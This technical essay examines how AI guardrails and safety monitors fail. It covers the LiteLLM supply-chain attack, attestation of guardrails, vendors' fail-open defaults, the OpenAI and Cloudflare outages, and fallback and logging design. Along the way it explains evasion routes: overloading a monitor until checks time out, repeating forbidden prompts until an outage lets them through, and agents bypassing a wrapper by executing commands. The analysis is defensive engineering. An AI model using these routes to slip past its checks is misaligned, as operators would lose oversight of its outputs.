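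LiteLLM has around 97 million downloads a month, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands*. At a steady rate, that would be about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The number of infected computers was probably much lower, because many downloads would have been of older versions and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Comparitech also gives an estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials, which is plausible only because a single computer can hold many.

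Companies that had "pinned" LiteLLM, or set their software to install one exact older version, were safe. So were users of LiteLLM's official packaged gateway, which pins its components, and customers of its hosted service. Some companies that installed LiteLLM themselves were exposed, so running a gateway locally doesn't protect a company from its supplier's mistakes.

LiteLLM describes the malware as a credential stealer and reports no tampering with guardrails. But code inside the gateway could also have changed "block" verdicts to "allow", or copied every conversation. Anderson warned of this danger in 1972, writing that a customer who leaves maintenance to the manufacturer can't be certain that nobody has inserted a "trap door".

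Pinning also prevents a gateway from receiving urgent repairs automatically. One solution is to update the detection rules often but the gateway's code only after a review. A bad rule can still cause a lot of trouble, but it's less likely than bad code to steal a database password.

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its publishing credentials and built a new release process. It now signs its packaged gateways so that customers can check where a copy came from. The public source code had been clean throughout, so customers could not have discovered the attack by reading it. To rule out this kind of attack, a customer needs to know which code is running.

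### Proving that a guardrail ran

An operator could fabricate the log it shows a user as evidence that every answer passed a safety check. Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware or cloud system isolates from the rest, to produce a signed statement of which program ran there.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. When the wrapper starts, the isolated environment records *m*, a hash of the wrapper's code, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay secret because *m* doesn't cover it.

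When a user sends a question *x* and the agent produces an answer *r*, the wrapper computes

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The environment signs a document containing *m* and *d*, using a key that the developer can't access. The user can then check that the signature comes from the hardware or cloud company, that *m* matches the hash of the public wrapper, and that *d* matches the question they asked and the answer they received. If the developer skipped the guardrail and sent a different answer, at least one check should fail.

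The team ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on Amazon's cloud and tried to cheat the system. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 tests, one byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. The checks detected every change. The team also measured the delay:

| Task | Normal server | Isolated environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
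| Writing the answer, same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer, same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. With Llama Guard, the total rose from about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds. The paper reports an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two Llama Guard rows, but the average across all four rows is 30%. Times varied widely between requests, so small differences between rows mean little. The extra second would be acceptable in many chats, but the isolated environment also needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour (about $138 a month) instead of $0.0104 (about $7.50 a month).

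The method doesn't fit streaming well, because *d* covers the whole answer. For the hypothetical answer, the proof would arrive after about 10 seconds, when the user may already have read the harmful part. The wrapper could instead sign each 50-character chunk, which would require 64 signatures, one every 156 milliseconds. Each signature takes 98 milliseconds, so the system could just keep up if it served only one user.

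A valid proof doesn't show that the answer is safe. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts, so many harmful answers could come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test harmful answers on a private copy until one gets through. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users with false advice while presenting a genuine proof.

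The proof also depends on the wrapper having no security holes. The agent runs inside the same environment, so if the wrapper lets it execute commands, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only instructions for the model, not executable code. This would make the system safer but rule out some useful agents. The environment also contains a Linux kernel and other supporting software, so it falls far short of Anderson's third condition.

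Users still have to trust the company that provides the isolated environment, in this case Amazon, and they may have to trust other companies too. In these tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the code that called the service but not the computer that returned the verdict. A user who already trusts an outside monitoring company could get similar evidence with less overhead if that company signed its verdicts together with a hash of the text. The signature would show that the monitor had judged exactly that text, but the user's application would still have to reject answers that arrived without one.

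## What happens when the monitor is slow or unavailable

Attestation can prove that a check ran, but it doesn't guarantee that every check will finish in time. Detectors can crash, networks can lose messages, and a busy monitoring service can return its result too late. The enforcement point then has to either release the output without the result (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

### Documented defaults

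Vendors usually make this choice for their customers by setting a default. The table below compares seven safeguards, including those described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, and *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, which covers a gateway from the software company WSO2. Arcjet, which sells security tools to developers, sets a different default for each of two ways to call its detector.

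| Safeguard | Default when the check fails | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI's built-in filter | The request completes unfiltered | Look for an error marker in the results |
| Google's Model Armor, built into its agent platform | The request continues unscreened | Screen the text with a separate call to Model Armor |
| Copilot Studio with an outside monitor | The agent uses the tool | Choose "Block the query" |
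| OpenAI's Guardrails library | The request continues | Turn on strict mode, which raises an error |
| Arcjet | A direct call lets the text through, but a wrapped tool call doesn't run | Test whether a direct call failed open |
| Undercurrent's inline probes | The answer waits as long as the probe takes | Set a time limit, then continue or abort |
| WSO2's gateway with Azure Content Safety | The gateway returns an error | Turn on "Passthrough On Error" |

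Two products that rely on Microsoft's detectors can behave in opposite ways during an outage. WSO2's gateway fails closed by default. It sends text to a Microsoft detection service and returns an error if the call fails. Azure OpenAI's built-in filter looks for the same four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) but fails open, letting text through unchecked when the filter is unavailable.

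The gateway also has separate settings for prompts and answers. An operator could fail open on prompts and closed on answers. If the monitor then failed on a single prompt, the user wouldn't be interrupted, and the gateway would still check the answer. In a full outage, though, the gateway would block every answer.

Model Armor's behavior depends on what is missing. If Google routes a request to a region that lacks the customer's template, the file that defines what to screen for, the request fails. If Model Armor isn't available in the region, the request continues without screening. Permission and quota problems produce error messages in blocking mode. A customer who tests only for a missing template could therefore wrongly conclude that the setup always fails closed.

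Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio is inconsistent about what happens when a monitor replies late. One page describes a setting for monitors that reply late or with an error. By default the agent carries on, and the stricter option is "Block the query". But according to a note on the same page, the agent runs the tool whenever it gets no verdict within one second, and the note makes no exception for the stricter option. Microsoft's guide for developers of monitoring services also treats a late reply as "allow" and doesn't mention the setting.

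The most likely explanation is that the note and the guide both describe the default. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, a community guide for financial companies last checked against the product in February 2026, partly supports this. It describes an agent set to "Block" as stopping when the monitor fails, but it mentions timeouts only for agents set to "Allow", so it doesn't establish what an agent set to "Block" does after a missed deadline.

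A customer can check whether an agent set to "Block" still uses its tools when the monitor is slow by connecting a test monitor that waits two seconds before every reply. If it does, anyone who can slow the real monitor down can get around it. The connection test that Copilot Studio runs during setup wouldn't reveal this, because it checks only that the monitor can be reached and works at that moment.

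### What 99.9% availability means

Suppose the model works 99.9% of the time, the monitor works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. A service that fails closed can answer only when both work:

fail-closed availability = model availability × monitor availability = 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

If the service refuses requests when the monitor fails, adding the monitor doubles the expected downtime, from about 8.8 hours a year to about 17.5. Failing open, which lets those requests through unscreened, keeps availability at 99.9%. At 10 million requests a day, the monitor's failures affect about 10,000 of them under either policy.

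Leaving 10,000 requests unscreened may add little to the number of harmful requests the detector already misses. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches 95% of those, it misses about 500 harmful requests a day while working normally. The 10,000 unscreened requests contain about 10 more. A service that fails closed would stop those 10 but also refuse about 9,990 harmless requests. On these numbers, failing open looks better for most chatbots.

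If an agent makes 20 tool calls per task and each check fails independently 0.1% of the time, about 2% of tasks will have at least one failed check. In Copilot Studio, a block ends the agent's work, so failing closed could lose all of those tasks.

These averages are misleading when failures cluster. A monitor with 99.9% availability might fail for a few seconds every hour, or it might fail once a year for almost nine hours. In the second case, about 3.65 million requests in a row would go unscreened. An attacker could discover the outage by sending the same forbidden prompt every ten minutes until it worked, and then send thousands more, which would raise the share of harmful requests above one in 1,000.

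An attacker may not even have to wait for an outage, because extra traffic can make the monitor miss its deadline. In the simple queue model used earlier for monitoring services, the share of checks that take longer than a deadline *D* is

e^(−*D* × (1 − *u*) / *c*)

where *c* is the average classification time and *u* is the fraction of the time that the processor is busy. With a classification time of 50 milliseconds and a deadline of one second, the results are:

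| Processor busy | Average time per check | Checks that miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 ms | 1.8% |
| 90% | 500 ms | 13.5% |
| 95% | 1,000 ms | 37% |

About 19% more traffic is enough to push the processor from 80% to 95% busy. If the service fails closed, 37% of all tool calls then fail, so an attacker can disrupt the service for everyone. If it fails open, those calls run unchecked instead. An attacker who sends the same harmful call three times, far enough apart for the delays to be independent, has about a 75% chance that at least one goes unchecked.

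A service with many processors can run closer to full capacity before delays grow, but the delays then grow more suddenly. Limiting how much each account can send makes the service harder to overload, and reserving capacity for each customer keeps one customer's flood of requests from slowing the others.

### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

A timeout limits how long the enforcement point waits for a verdict. Undercurrent, the activation probe library, has no timeout by default, so a stuck inline probe holds up the answer. Khatri's example uses a limit of 250 milliseconds. If a probe times out or crashes, the answer either continues or is aborted, depending on which the operator has chosen. Khatri considers continuing appropriate for quality monitors, and aborting appropriate for safety checks where unchecked text is worse than a cut-off answer.

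Even with a timeout, the service becomes slow if every check times out. Suppose the probe that checks each token of the hypothetical answer is stuck, with a limit of 250 milliseconds and the "continue" setting. Each token takes 262.5 milliseconds instead of 12.5, so the answer takes three and a half minutes instead of 10 seconds, and the user still gets all 600 harmful tokens.

A circuit breaker is meant to prevent these repeated waits. A typical breaker stops calling a component for a while after it fails a certain number of times. Undercurrent's breaker counts consecutive timeouts and crashes at each point where a probe reads the model, across all users' requests. After five, the default limit, it instead returns that point to the mode that has no time limit, logs a warning, and sends a flag to the operator's monitoring records. One success resets the count.

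The effect of this depends on why the probe was failing. If the probe needs 300 milliseconds, it times out at 250 every time. After the breaker trips, the library waits long enough to get real verdicts, so the answer is slow but no longer unchecked. If the probe hangs permanently, the answer hangs too, and on vLLM the other users in the batch would probably have to wait as well.

The service could stop after five timeouts even if the operator chose "continue" to keep it running. The breaker prioritizes checking over speed, which is defensible for a safety probe but surprising for a quality monitor. Someone has to respond to the warning quickly.

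The breaker can also miss a probe that fails often but not consistently. If a probe repeatedly fails four times and then succeeds once, the count of consecutive failures never reaches five, even though 80% of its readings fail. An operator could catch this by also tracking the share of failures over the last few hundred readings.

Retries help when failures are isolated. If 1% of checks fail independently, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.01%. Both attempts must fit within the deadline, so with a one-second limit, each could take just under 500 milliseconds.

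Retries make an overload worse. If the gateway repeats every failed check twice, a monitor that is failing all its checks receives three times its normal traffic. One remedy is exponential backoff, waiting longer before each new attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Undercurrent does this when it sends probe results to an outside log, and it saves undelivered results in a local file. A delay of a minute is acceptable for a log entry but not for a verdict on a streaming answer.

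### OpenAI's outage in December 2024

On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services slowed down or stopped for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements about other software. OpenAI had introduced it to make its systems more reliable.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers managed by a program called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the servers, and a data plane, which runs the models and other workloads. The telemetry service made every server send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request used more resources in larger clusters. The control plane failed in most of the large clusters.

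The data plane could mostly have kept running without the control plane, but OpenAI's services found one another through DNS, an address lookup system that depended on the control plane.

OpenAI had tested the telemetry service the day before, on a cluster too small to show the problem. During the rollout, each server also cached recent addresses, so services kept working until those addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. By then, OpenAI had installed the telemetry service almost everywhere.

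Detection worked well. Engineers received an alert at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. But they needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and it was too overloaded for them to access. They made clusters smaller, blocked some requests to the control plane and gave it more servers until they could remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

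The telemetry service did not check text for harm, but a detector in the same clusters could fail the same way. As the stored addresses expired, a gateway might still have had a working address for the model but not for the detector. If the gateway failed open, it would then have sent out unchecked answers. OpenAI's account doesn't mention this happening.

A similar lockout could also prevent remediation. An operator might know within minutes that a detector is blocking everyone, or that a model is producing harmful answers, and still be unable to send the command to fix it. OpenAI said it would build emergency access to the control plane and make the data plane less dependent on the control plane. It also planned to deliberately release some bad changes to test whether its systems detect them and roll them back.

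### Cloudflare's outage in November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management, a close parallel to a harm detector in a gateway, failed on November 18, 2025. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person, and website owners can block requests with suspicious scores.

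*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes to keep up with new bots and sends it to every machine in its network. At 11:05 UTC, a change to database permissions caused the query behind the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200.

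Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently:

| Proxy | What the software did | What happened to visitors |
|---|---|---|
| New version, FL2 | It crashed while loading the file | They got error pages |
| Old version, FL | It gave every request a score of zero | Sites that blocked bots also blocked many real people, while sites that ignored the score worked normally |

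The new version failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behavior for this case. The old version's failure is more worrying for harm detectors because it produced a number that looked like a valid score. At Cloudflare, a score of zero marks a request as a bot, so the mistake blocked people. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, zero means harmless, so the same mistake would let every harmful answer through without an error message.

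The outage was also hard to diagnose. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good or a bad file. The network kept recovering and failing, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to go down at the same time. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and most traffic recovered at 14:30, after engineers put back an old file.

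Even then, a backlog of login attempts, along with automatic retries, overloaded the dashboard that customers use to manage their sites. It wasn't fully available again until about 15:30. A monitoring service could have the same problem if every gateway resent its failed checks the moment the service came back.

Cloudflare had a second outage on December 5. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected roughly 28% of the applications behind its network, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Launches "Code Orange"* (2026). Both outages followed configuration changes that reached the whole network almost instantly.

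Cloudflare has since changed how it releases such files. A system called Snapstone sends a new configuration to a small part of the network first, checks for problems and rolls the change back if it finds any. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it can't do that either, it fails open or closed, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen for that case, and Bot Management now fails open.

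That choice makes sense for bots, because letting in some unwanted visitors usually does much less damage than taking thousands of sites offline. Cloudflare's Access product, which controls who can open a company's internal applications, instead failed closed during the November outage. People couldn't log in, but nobody got past a failed login, and existing sessions kept working. A detector for nerve-agent recipes is more like Access, because one mistake could be disastrous.

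Failing stale, which means continuing to use the last good file, is a good first choice for most detectors because last week's blocklist still catches most of what this week's would. It is riskier for activation probes if the model has changed since that file was made, because the old threshold may no longer fit.

Cloudflare had also relied on its own products to reach the systems that needed repair. It built backup access for 18 key services and tested it on April 7, 2026, in a drill with more than 200 people.

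### Why local monitors can fail together

Cloudflare's bot detector ran inside the proxy on each machine and needed no network call to produce a score. It still failed across the whole network because every machine loaded the same bad file. Running a detector locally avoids failures in the network link to an outside service, but a shared file, bug or login system can still disable every copy.

This also limits the value of a backup. If two monitors are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.0001% of the time, which affects about 10 of the 10 million daily requests. If a shared file causes all their failures, as can happen with two copies of the same detector, both go down together and about 10,000 requests are affected. An operator can make the failures more independent by using two different detectors, or at least by updating the second copy a few hours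 after the first.

A shared failure is less dangerous when it stops the model as well as its monitor, as a power cut might, because the model then produces no answers to screen. The dangerous case is a failure that disables every monitor and leaves the model running.

A local detector can also crash the program it runs in, as Cloudflare's did in the new proxy. Running the detector as a separate program on the same machine prevents that, but the gateway still needs a rule for what to do without a verdict.

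### Fallbacks between open and closed

When the main monitor fails, the gateway can switch to a simpler local detector, a weaker model, an agent without tools, or delayed delivery, so the operator doesn't have to either let everything through or stop everything.

Suppose the monitor stops responding two seconds into the hypothetical answer. The gateway buffers the text in 200-character chunks (about 50 tokens each) and waits up to one second for each verdict. Before the failure, each check took a tenth of a second, so the user has received three chunks. The fourth chunk, which is still harmless, never gets a verdict.

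| Rule | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | All 800 tokens, 600 of them harmful | No protection |
| Fail closed | 150 harmless tokens | Harmless answers also stop |
| Simpler local detector | 200 harmless tokens, if it recognizes the harm | More mistakes than the main monitor |
| Weaker model | 150 harmless tokens, then whatever the weaker model writes | Worse answers, which may also be harmful |
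| No tool use | All 800 tokens | Harmful text still gets out |
| Delayed delivery | 150 harmless tokens, and the rest only if the monitor later approves it | A wait of unknown length |

The local detector is probably the best general choice. Of the 10,000 requests that arrive during the average day's monitor failures, 10 are harmful. If the detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it would refuse about 500 harmless requests a day and miss one harmful request every two days on average. Failing closed would refuse about 20 times as many harmless requests. But the local detector has to keep working when the main monitor fails, so it shouldn't share the monitor's configuration file or login system.

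Falling back to a weaker model during a monitor outage helps only if that model can't do the same harm. The model also needs enough spare capacity, because all the traffic could suddenly shift to it.

Turning off an agent's tools suits agents that can take irreversible actions. A support agent could still answer questions and draft an email, but the user would have to send it. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting* recommends a version of this for Copilot Studio. If Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions fails in a region, administrators should make the remaining content filter as strict as possible and shut down high-risk agents, such as those that search the web and so may read text written by an attacker.

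The guide allows 30 minutes for these steps. At 10 million requests a day, about 208,000 would arrive in that time. An outage as short as Cloudflare's second one would be over before the administrators finished. The gateway should therefore switch to the fallback automatically, and people can decide later whether to keep using it.

Delayed delivery creates a backlog. After a 25-minute outage, a monitor that can handle 25% more than normal traffic would need 100 minutes to catch up. If it checked the oldest answers first, even new users would have to wait, so it would be better to check new traffic first and use the spare capacity for the backlog.

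A developer could also have a coding agent ask its user for permission when the monitor doesn't respond. Claude Code's auto mode already asks the user when an agent keeps trying blocked actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The Decoder reports that this happens after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Since Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands, it would be wise to save these requests for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and to refuse the most dangerous ones outright.

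### Recording that a check didn't run

In OpenAI's Guardrails library, a check that fails to run returns "tripwire_triggered=False" by default, the same value as a check that ran and found nothing wrong. If an application logs only this value, its operators can't tell from the logs whether the detector was broken or there were no harmful requests.

A guardrail library from Mend, a security company, records separately whether it found a violation and whether the check itself failed. When a check fails to complete, the library sets "enforcement_triggered" to false and "execution_failed" to true, so anyone reading the log can see that the content wasn't checked. Arcjet warns that an "ALLOW" from a direct call doesn't prove that its rules ran, and provides a function developers can use to check whether the call failed open.

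Azure's error marker is easy to overlook. When the filter fails, the application still receives a success code and the normal signal that the answer is complete. The error appears only in a separate field, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check this field. An application that doesn't will show the user an unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter.

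A monitor can also be running normally while every check fails. *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting* describes Copilot Studio agents whose login details for the monitor are wrong. The monitor rejects each request as unauthorized, so it never evaluates the agents' tool calls. By default, the agents keep working and no alerts appear, so a security team that looks only at alerts would miss the failure.

The log should distinguish at least three results: harmful, found safe, and not checked. When an output wasn't checked, the log should also record why and which fallback the gateway used. It should include planned gaps too. For example, Model Armor's integration with Google's agent platform can't screen PDFs, so an answer about an uploaded PDF contract may have passed the check even though the contract itself was never screened. An alarm on the share of unchecked traffic would catch both outages and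 misconfigured monitors. It should run outside the monitor so that a monitor failure doesn't disable the alarm too.

If the operator has a clear record and has kept the text, it can also run the missed checks after the outage. At 50 milliseconds each, 10,000 checks take one processor a little over eight minutes. If a check finds malware instructions, the operator can't take back the answer, but it can still suspend the account or warn a likely victim.
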